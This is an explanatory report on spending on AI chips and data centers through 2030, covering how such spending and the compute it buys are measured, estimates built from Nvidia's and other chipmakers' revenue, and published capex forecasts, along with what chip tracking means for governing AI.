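# AI chip spending to 2030 and what it means for compute governance

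## What are AI chips, and what does it mean to govern AI through them?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Chatbots, image generators and similar systems run on neural networks, which are essentially very large tables of numbers. Getting an answer from one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip does thousands of the multiplications at once, which makes it much faster at this work than a general-purpose processor. The companies that build the most capable systems use hundreds of thousands of these chips, and spending on the chips and the data centers around them has reached close to a trillion dollars a year in 2026. Compute governance is the idea that governments could influence AI by tracking the chips or deciding who may have them.

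### GPUs and custom chips

Every phone and laptop contains a central processing unit (CPU), a chip that can handle almost any task. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024), an explainer on Google's company blog, describes the graphics processing unit (GPU) as more specialized than the CPU, and Google's own tensor processing unit (TPU) as more specialized still. GPUs were first made to draw images, which, like training neural networks, involves many small calculations that can run at the same time. Researchers started to train neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that step. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use, and AMD sells a smaller number.

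Google took another route by designing a chip for AI and little else. It did so because it had worked out, about a decade before the explainer appeared, that it would have to double its number of computers if every user talked to its speech recognition service for three minutes a day. Amazon's Trainium is a similar custom chip.

Unlike GPUs, custom chips often have no market price, so spending on them has to be measured differently. Because Google was long the only direct customer for its TPUs, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database values a TPU at what Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, plans to adjust this method as outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs too.

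By late 2025 the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but more than 66% of the computing capacity. Because a chip count is a poor measure of computing capacity, the field uses other measures.

### How to count compute

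"Compute" is the usual word for computing power, and it can refer to a quantity of chips or a quantity of arithmetic. Arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of arithmetic, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it is done.

xAI used about 500 trillion trillion operations (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) to train its 2025 model Grok 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has a planned speed of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and could in principle do it in about three days. A real run would take longer because chips do not hold their top speed throughout a job.

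In training, chips make a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to fit a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for paying users or for the developer's own research. Each inference takes very little compute, but a popular model performs a vast number of them. The same chips can generally do both jobs, and their owner can switch them between the two, so a purchase order does not show whether they will train new models or run existing ones.

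Epoch AI compares different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which works well for AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It is based on chip specifications, and a chip runs below its rated speed when memory or network links cannot deliver data fast enough.

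The price of a chip is an even worse guide to its computing power. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years over the longer run, so spending and compute grow at different rates.

### From chip to data center

A server is a computer that holds several AI chips along with CPUs, storage and the wiring between them. Servers are mounted in racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an industry standard, puts 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large chillers. Many racks connected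 by a fast network form a cluster, which Sastry and colleagues define as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. The data center is the building or campus that houses the cluster, along with its cooling and electrical equipment.

Electricity limits what a site can hold, so the industry measures a site's size by the power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes. A stated capacity may refer to the chips, all the computing equipment or the whole site. Epoch AI calculates that in a site full of GB200 systems at peak load, the complete servers draw 1.53 watts for each watt that goes to the GPUs. Network switches and other equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, so the whole site draws 2.44 watts for each watt of GPU power. A site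 that draws 1 GW in all can thus power about 0.41 GW of GPUs, or some 400,000 chips at 1,000 watts each.

Cost estimates have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Dividing the same cost by total site power gives a figure nearer $30 billion per gigawatt.

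### The layers of spending

Spending falls into nested categories that match the equipment. The narrowest covers only the chips. The next adds the rest of the servers and the networking, and the one after that adds the land, buildings, cooling and power supply. The broadest is a company's total capital expenditure, or capex, which is everything it spends on long-lived assets, including many unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle.

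Suppose that such a company has capex of $100 in one year. The division below is an invention, but its proportions are realistic.

| What the money buys | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $20 | $20 |
| Custom AI chips | $10 | $30 |
| The rest of the AI servers, and networking | $25 | $55 |
| Land, buildings, cooling and power for AI | $25 | $80 |
| Warehouses, offices, ordinary cloud computers | $20 | $100 |

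This company's "GPU spending" is $20 and its spending on AI chips is $30. Its "AI spending" is $55 without the buildings or $80 with them, though a headline may use the full capex of $100. Treating all of that capex as GPU purchases would overstate GPU spending fivefold. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in autumn 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion and that GPUs make up 39% of it (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*). In the table, AI chips of both kinds make up a similar share, 37.5% of the $80.

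"AI spending" can also exceed capex, because it may include electricity, salaries and rent. When a developer rents chips from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler has already recorded their purchase as capex, so a total that includes both the purchase and the rent counts the same chips twice.

Electricity is a smaller part of a data center's cost than news coverage suggests. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a typical data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI spreads the upfront cost over the life of the assets at a commercial rate of return, which brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that total. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

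Companies do not report their spending in these layers. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the quarter to June, with roughly two thirds going to short-lived assets, "primarily CPUs and GPUs", for both AI and non-AI work. Microsoft did not say how much of that two thirds went to AI chips. The $41 billion also included $5.6 billion of finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants treat as purchases. Microsoft paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. *微软最新财报出炉*, a report by Lu Hanzhi (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives capex of $45.2 billion for the following quarter, with about three quarters going to short-lived assets. Some of that reflects higher prices for memory and storage, which add to spending without adding any compute.

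Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans capital expenditures of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, about 60% of it for servers and 40% for data centers and networking equipment. Epoch AI's cost model groups networking with servers instead, so comparing the two splits requires guessing how much the networking cost.

### Yearly purchases and the installed stock

Capex measures spending in a given year, whereas the stock of compute includes all the AI chips in service, whatever year they were bought. Epoch AI estimated that the chips delivered over the past several years totaled roughly 15 million H100 equivalents as of late 2025. This figure only approximates the installed stock, because some delivered chips are still awaiting installation and some older ones have presumably gone out of service.

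AI chip sales have grown so fast that each year's sales make up an unusually large share of all the compute ever sold. The capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the latest year's purchases would make up 60% of all the compute ever sold, and the latest two years' purchases 84%. A rule that applied only to newly sold chips would then cover most of the world's compute within two years. If growth slowed, the older chips outside the rule would matter for longer.

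### Governing AI through chips

The case for such rules rests on how compute differs from data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs to AI that Sastry and colleagues name. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and the most capable models need very many of them. Few companies can make these chips, and one of them, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading designs, mostly in Taiwan. Counting the chips can therefore reveal something about who is able to build advanced AI, and withholding them can influence who does. Sastry and colleagues also stress that compute is not all that matters, since some specialized systems with dangerous uses, such as military ones, may need little of it.

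Outsiders can already count AI chips to a degree. Satellite images show the chillers beside large data centers, and permits and company statements help with the rest. By September 2026, the tracker described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, up from about 15% across 13 sites in November 2025. Satellite images don't show who is using the chips, and Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often don't know.

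Future spending could make it easier or harder to govern AI through chips. Forecasts of annual spending in 2030 range from about $1 trillion to $4 trillion, though they differ in what they include. Spending on that scale might go into a few sites that only a handful of companies can afford and that are too large to hide. Or it might pay for new chip factories in more countries and spread so many chips among so many owners that no government could keep track of them. Larger sales would also give chip sellers more reason to fight restrictions, because they would have more to lose.

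## How much is spent on AI chips now, and how is it measured?

Buyers spent roughly $330 billion on AI chips in the year to October 2026. Nobody publishes that total, so it has to be estimated, mostly from the accounts of Nvidia, which receives about four fifths of the money, and less reliably from analysts' estimates for the other chipmakers. The larger figure of nearly $1 trillion is based on buyers' spending and covers far more than chips.

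### Nvidia's sales and its customers' capex

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center products brought in $107.6 billion of it, or 93%. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the first sales of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, at about $20 billion.

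Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, plus or minus 3%, assuming no sales of data center compute to China. The outlook, given in full in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, covers an extra week, so revenue would grow by 12% but sales per week by only about 4%.

Nvidia's data center sales totaled $334 billion in the year to October 2026. This figure adds up the latest four quarters, from Nvidia's table of quarterly revenue and its July results, because a single quarter is a poor guide when sales grow this fast.

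On the buyers' side, the market research firm TrendForce estimated in October 2026 that nine cloud providers would have capex of $957 billion that year, up 106% from 2025. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists them as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Adding Nvidia's sales to this capex would count some spending twice. If Microsoft pays Nvidia $1 billion for GPUs, Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue and Microsoft records $1 billion of capex, but only $1 billion was spent. Often, companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy Nvidia's GPUs, build them into servers and sell the servers on. If Microsoft buys a server from Dell, the same GPU is counted in Nvidia's revenue, Dell's revenue and Microsoft's capex.

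The $957 billion also excludes some of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia divides its data center customers into Hyperscale, which consists of the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and a second group made up of specialized AI clouds that rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, along with industrial companies and other businesses. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, gives $60.1 billion for Hyperscale in the latest quarter and $47.5 billion for the second group. With the $48.7 billion that S&P Global (2026) reports for Hyperscale in the quarter to July, the Hyperscale total for the year comes to about $180 billion. The other $154 billion came largely from companies outside TrendForce's nine. As a measure of AI spending, TrendForce's figure therefore includes things unrelated to AI and omits many of the buyers.

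### From revenue to a count of chips

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips it sells. It gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Epoch AI instead estimates the number sold from revenue, and its *Methodology* describes the full procedure. The quarter to October 26, 2025 is a good example because most of the inputs are public.

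The calculation starts with data center revenue, which was $51.2 billion in that quarter. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* divides it into $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking, meaning the switches and cables that connect chips. Epoch AI excludes networking and assumes that 1% to 5% of compute revenue comes from software and cloud services. Subtracting 3% leaves $41.7 billion for hardware.

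The next step is to divide that sum among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. According to VectorShift's notes on the quarter's earnings call, Hopper sales were about $2 billion, and sales of the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules for China, were about $50 million. The remaining $39.7 billion must have come from Blackwell, with about two thirds of it from the B300.

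Epoch AI then divides each sum by an estimated chip price. Prices from press reports and analysts differ, so it uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300. The table below uses the geometric mean of each range. Finally, Epoch AI converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents. The B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips, have a rated 8-bit speed about 2.5 times that of an H100, while the H20's is 0.15 times.

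| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $43,100 | 613,000 | 2.5 | 1,533,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 | 2.5 | 888,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 | 1 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $11,400 | 4,400 | 0.15 | 700 |
| All | $41.7 billion | | about 1.05 million | | about 2.5 million |

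The result depends on the prices. The same revenue would have bought about 2.8 million H100e if every price were at the bottom of its range, and about 2.2 million if every price were at the top. Epoch AI therefore runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, and reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

Its own estimate for the last three months of 2025 was 2.96 million H100e, as quoted in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026). Those months fall mostly in Nvidia's next financial quarter, when compute revenue rose to $51.3 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Scaling up the worked example for that growth, and weighting the two quarters by the number of days in each that fall within the period, gives about 2.9 million H100e. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the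 prices, because both calculations use the same ones.

The conversion to H100e matters most when sales include weak chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s and 274,000 H20s in the third quarter of 2024. The H20s made up a quarter of the chips but only 5% of the computing capacity.

The first step has become harder since then. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia began splitting its data center revenue by type of customer instead of by product. It still reported the old split as well that quarter, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. Compute made up 80% of data center revenue, down from 84% in the quarter in the worked example and 89% in the year to January 2025. Networking sales had tripled in a year, partly because each rack of Blackwell chips contains so much wiring. If compute has stayed at 80%, it accounted for about $86 billion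 of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the latest quarter, and about $270 billion over the year to October 2026.

### How accurate the count is

Epoch AI could test its model in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment totals. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the usual count is 3 million Blackwells.

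| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The total number of chips in Epoch AI's model differs from Nvidia's by only 2%. But the model has too many of the older Hopper chips and too few of the newer, more powerful Blackwell chips, so its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is about 7% below Nvidia's. Epoch AI gives several possible reasons, including that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high.

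This test is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI had already used the disclosure to set some of its prices. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a code error in January 2026. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's number, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back down. The Blackwell comparison is better evidence, and there the model's estimate was about 15% too low.

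Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips has a range of roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which often have narrower intervals. For example, its estimate of 791,000 H100s and H200s for late 2024 had an interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to count

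Epoch AI has no TPU revenue figure to start from, so it uses the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from the factory. Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in 2025. Its executives said custom processors made up around 65% of this, or $13 billion, and analysts attribute about $12 billion of that to Google.

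Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at around 60% of the selling price. For the TPUv7, this gives a manufacturing cost of about $5,000 and a price to Google of about $12,000. Other estimates of the price to Google range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of TPU generations is even harder to estimate, because Google says little about it. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of Broadcom's margins and its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved from each generation to the next. These changes raised its estimate of Google's spending by only about 3%, but raised its estimate of computing capacity by 36%. An estimate of spending on custom chips can therefore be nearly right even when the estimate of compute is far off.

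Amazon's chips are harder to count than Google's because its supply chain offers no equivalent of Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from satellite images of two large data centers in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. It then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times that figure, an error larger than its usual margin, and it has since adopted Amazon's number.

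China's output of AI chips is also uncertain. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI favors the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and it suspects the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China.

Putting these estimates together gives a rough total for 2025.

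| Chip designer | How the sum was reached | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue, February 2025 to January 2026 | $162 billion |
| Huawei | 800,000 chips at $15,000 to $20,000 each | $15 billion |
| Google | Its estimated share of Broadcom's revenue | $12 billion |
| AMD | Estimated share of its data center revenue, January to September only | $5 billion |
| Amazon | 1.1 million Trainium2 chips at $4,000 each | $4 billion |
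| Total | | about $200 billion |

The other four designers together took in a little over a fifth as much as Nvidia. If that proportion held in the following year, Nvidia's $270 billion or so of compute revenue implies total spending of about $330 billion for the year to October 2026. The true figure may be higher, because Google has started to supply TPUs to outside customers. The total also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of several startups, which Epoch AI believes make up less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. However, Nvidia's compute revenue includes some CPUs and server parts, which raises the estimate.

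Custom chips also cost much less per unit of computing power, at least for the companies that design them. A TPUv7 costs Google $12,000 and provides 2.3 H100e, which is about $5,200 per H100e. A B300 costs its buyer about $17,000 per H100e, much of which is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's share of spending is therefore larger than its share of compute, and a shift toward custom chips could hold down total spending while compute keeps growing.

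### What counts as capex

One problem with the buyers' figures is that companies define capex differently. Some, such as Microsoft, include finance leases in the capex they announce, and others don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* instead uses regulatory filings to calculate every company's capex as cash spending plus new finance leases.

By that measure, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly $500 billion in 2025. TrendForce's growth rate implies that those five companies and four Chinese ones together spent less, about $465 billion. Adding companies can't lower the total, so the two estimates must define capex differently. The gap is a reason to treat any figure for total capex as uncertain by at least a tenth, even for a year that has ended.

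Capex unrelated to AI also differs between companies. Amazon's includes warehouses, delivery equipment and satellites for its internet service. Oracle and Microsoft have fewer businesses outside computing, but both buy ordinary servers for customers who don't need AI.

### The share of spending that goes on chips

The cost of building a single data center is easier to break down than a company's capex. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Bernstein estimates $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the figure was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, but Bernstein suspected that this was based on later, more expensive chips.

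Bernstein's and Epoch AI's figures differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein puts the cost of a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at $5.9 million, made up of $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building, power and cooling around it. At that price, $35 billion pays for about 5,900 racks, so each rack's share of the gigawatt is about 170 kilowatts. The rack draws only about 132 kilowatts, so Bernstein's gigawatt seems to cover the whole site, including the cooling. Measured the same way, Epoch AI's figure is closer to $30 billion, which is lower than Bernstein's.

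GPUs account for 39% of Bernstein's total, or about $32,000 per GPU, which is just below Epoch AI's price range for the B200. Networking accounts for another 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and cooling account for nearly a third. CPUs and storage cost little by comparison.

Epoch AI's cost of $44 billion per gigawatt can be divided in a similar way. One gigawatt of server power is enough for about 7,600 racks, or 545,000 GPUs. At $37,200 each, the GPUs would cost about $20 billion, or 46% of the total. Across the full range of B200 prices, the GPUs' share runs from 41% to 52%.

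Both calculations assume that the data center uses Nvidia's chips. Bernstein estimates that custom chips would cut the total cost by about 19%. If all of that saving came from the price of the chips, chips would account for $20 of every $81 spent, or about 25%. A company that filled two thirds of its new capacity with custom chips and the rest with Nvidia's would then spend about 30% of the total on chips. The share also depends on Nvidia's pricing, since Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of Bernstein's total. Price competition could lower the share considerably without reducing the number of chips.

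A reasonable central estimate is that chips account for 40% of spending on AI data centers as a whole, with a range of 30% to 50%. Their share of the hyperscalers' total capex is smaller. Nvidia's sales to its Hyperscale customers came to $106 billion in the year to January 2026. If those customers bought the usual mix of products, about $88 billion of that was for compute. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips bring the chip total to about $105 billion, or 21% of the five American hyperscalers' capex of nearly $500 billion in 2025. Including AMD's chips would raise the share slightly.

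Some of the gap between 21% and 40% comes from spending unrelated to AI. Some is probably due to timing, because a company that is expanding quickly pays for land, buildings and power equipment before it buys the chips. If that is right, the chips' share of capex should rise when construction slows. Alternatively, if AI data centers make up 80% of capex and chips are 40% of their cost, chips account for 32% of capex. A range of 20% to 35% covers both approaches, with 25% as a rough central figure.

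Applying that range to TrendForce's $957 billion implies that the nine companies will spend between $190 billion and $335 billion on AI chips in 2026. A forecast of $1 trillion a year for 2030 would mean about $400 billion of chips if it covered only AI data centers, but about $250 billion if it covered all of the hyperscalers' capex.

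## What do forecasts say will be spent by 2030?

Converted into spending on AI chips in 2030 alone, forecasts of AI spending range from about $300 billion to $1.7 trillion. The original figures are hard to compare because some cover every data center in the world, others cover only a few American companies, and several are five- or six-year totals that look alike but measure different things. The lower forecasts look too low, because forecasts for 2027 are already higher.

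### Capacity multiplied by cost

*The cost of compute*, an April 2025 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, forecast that companies would need to invest $5.2 trillion in AI data centers by 2030. It based this on an estimate that the world would need 156 GW of AI data center capacity in 2030, with 125 GW of that added between 2025 and 2030. About 60% of the money would go to chips and other computing hardware, 25% to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% to land and construction. Data centers for ordinary computing would need another $1.5 trillion, for a total of $6.7 trillion.

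McKinsey's low scenario adds 78 GW of AI capacity for $3.7 trillion, and its high scenario adds 205 GW for $7.9 trillion. In all three of its scenarios, the total is almost exactly $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for every gigawatt added. The fixed $1.1 trillion probably pays for replacing old chips. According to a note in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), McKinsey assumes that owners replace their AI chips every four years, so some spending would continue even if nobody built another data center.

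The research firm SemiAnalysis expects far more capacity. In a 2026 interview on Dwarkesh's podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*), its founder, Dylan Patel, said the firm expects the world to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, roughly 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. SemiAnalysis expects capital spending to total about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029.

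Patel's yearly figures are loose and vary with what he includes. For 2028 he gave both "more than $2 trillion" and $3 trillion to $4 trillion, with the higher range covering buildings and power plants as well as computing equipment. He and his host calculated that adding 100 GW a year would cost $5 trillion at current prices. Yearly spending could reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion if the industry were still growing, because companies pay for sites and power plants years before they use them. Patel doubted that spending would get that high, since he expects credit markets and politics to slow it.

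### Company plans and analysts' estimates

Goldman Sachs forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will spend a combined $5.3 trillion on capex in fiscal years 2025 to 2030. Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026) reports that this forecast was $4.5 trillion before the companies announced their first-quarter results. Goldman's article, *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026), describes the $5.3 trillion as spending "on AI and data centers", which is narrower than total capex.

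The other total is $7.6 trillion for the whole industry. According to investingLive, it covers the same period as the $5.3 trillion, but the yearly figures in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* run from 2026 to 2031. The figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to $6.0 trillion.

Goldman derived the $7.6 trillion from Wall Street's March 2026 estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue. It assumed Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing hardware, then added the cost of the buildings and power the hardware would need. For 2030, this gives $1,073 billion for hardware, $433 billion for data centers and $72 billion for power. At Goldman's assumed price of $80,500 per GPU, including a share of the server, the hardware spending would buy about 13 million GPUs. At 3,000 watts each, they would need about 40 GW.

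Goldman Sachs presents its $7.6 trillion figure as a baseline for testing other assumptions and does not try to forecast demand for AI. If Wall Street has underestimated Nvidia's sales, the figure is too low as well.

In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its forecast for worldwide AI-related capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. It expects hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, as Estrada (2026) reports in *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure*. If the $5.5 trillion total starts in 2026, at most $3.75 trillion remains for 2028 through 2030, or $1.25 trillion a year, which allows for little growth after 2027.

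Analysts who follow the hyperscalers also expect spending to level off after 2027. Their consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Like TrendForce's capex total, this measure omits many buyers and includes spending unrelated to AI, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out.

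### Market models and Nvidia's outlook

Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, forecasts capital spending on all data centers worldwide, including those that do no AI work. Early in 2026 it expected $1.7 trillion in 2030, about two thirds of it for servers with AI chips or similar accelerators, according to Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030*. By August it had raised the 2030 forecast to more than $3 trillion, according to TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*. The reasons quoted in Pipeline's *AI Buildout Maintains Momentum as Data Center Capex Surpasses $3 Trillion* include higher spending plans from hyperscalers and higher projections of data center power capacity.

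The accounting and consulting firm PwC expects much less. It commissioned Oxford Economics to model data center capital spending in 46 countries and territories and five regions. In the central scenario, spending rises from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. PwC expects spending to keep rising for decades because GPUs and servers need replacing every four to six years. It calculates that every $1 spent on construction leads to about $12 of spending on equipment over time.

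The best-known high forecast comes from Nvidia, whose executives told investors in November 2025 that the industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia can see its customers' orders and plans, so it has better information than most forecasters, but it also has an interest in persuading investors and suppliers that demand will keep growing.

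The table lists the forecasts as published.

| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Years | Amount | Annual or cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | April 2025 | AI data centers and their power, worldwide | 2025–2030 | $5.2 trillion (range $3.7–7.9 trillion) | Cumulative |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | AI capex worldwide | 2024–2029 | About $11 trillion | Cumulative |
| Goldman Sachs, four companies | June 2026 | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Fiscal 2025–2030 | $5.3 trillion | Cumulative |
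| Goldman Sachs, whole industry | Uses estimates from March 2026 | AI hardware, data centers and power, worldwide | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion | Cumulative |
| JPMorgan | June 2026 | AI-related capex worldwide | Through 2030 | $5.5 trillion | Cumulative |
| Analyst consensus, from Vanguard | Undated | All capex of hyperscalers | 2030 | $1.2 trillion | Annual |
| Dell'Oro, first forecast | Early 2026 | All data centers worldwide | 2030 | $1.7 trillion | Annual |
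| Dell'Oro, revised forecast | August 2026 | All data centers worldwide | 2030 | Over $3 trillion | Annual |
| PwC and Oxford Economics | Undated | All data centers in the countries and regions modeled | 2030 | $1.1 trillion | Annual |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | AI infrastructure worldwide | End of the decade | $3–4 trillion | Annual |

Goldman expects four companies to spend $5.3 trillion, about as much as McKinsey ($5.2 trillion) and JPMorgan ($5.5 trillion) expect from the whole world, so the three forecasts disagree despite their similar totals.

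### Chip spending in 2030

Comparing the forecasts requires converting the cumulative totals into annual figures for 2030, then isolating the part of that year's spending that pays for AI chips.

For McKinsey, the first step is to estimate 2030's share of spending from its schedule of new capacity. McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that annual additions of AI capacity will grow from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030, for a total of 124 GW. The final year therefore accounts for a quarter of the new capacity. If spending is proportional to capacity, that year also accounts for $1.3 trillion of the $5.2 trillion total. The same proportion gives about $0.9 trillion for the low scenario and $2.0 trillion for the high one.

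SemiAnalysis's $11 trillion total covers 2024 through 2029. The hyperscalers spent roughly $0.7 trillion in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Patel puts capex at about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2027, which leaves $7.3 trillion for 2028 and 2029. Dividing that in proportion to the capacity added each year gives $3.1 trillion for 2028 and $4.2 trillion for 2029. Patel expects annual capacity additions to keep growing after 2029, so $4.2 trillion is a cautious figure for 2030.

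The Goldman and JPMorgan forecasts give totals for several years, so spending in 2030 has to be estimated from them. The other forecasts include a figure for 2030. The four companies in Goldman's forecast spent $360 billion in 2025 and plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, which leaves $4.2 trillion of the forecast total for 2027 to 2030. Spending in 2030 would be $1.05 trillion if it were the same in each of those four years, or about $1.3 trillion if it grew at a constant rate from its 2026 level. JPMorgan forecasts $5.5 trillion over 2026 to 2030, an average of $1.1 trillion a year. Subtracting its hyperscaler forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of $1.25 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030.

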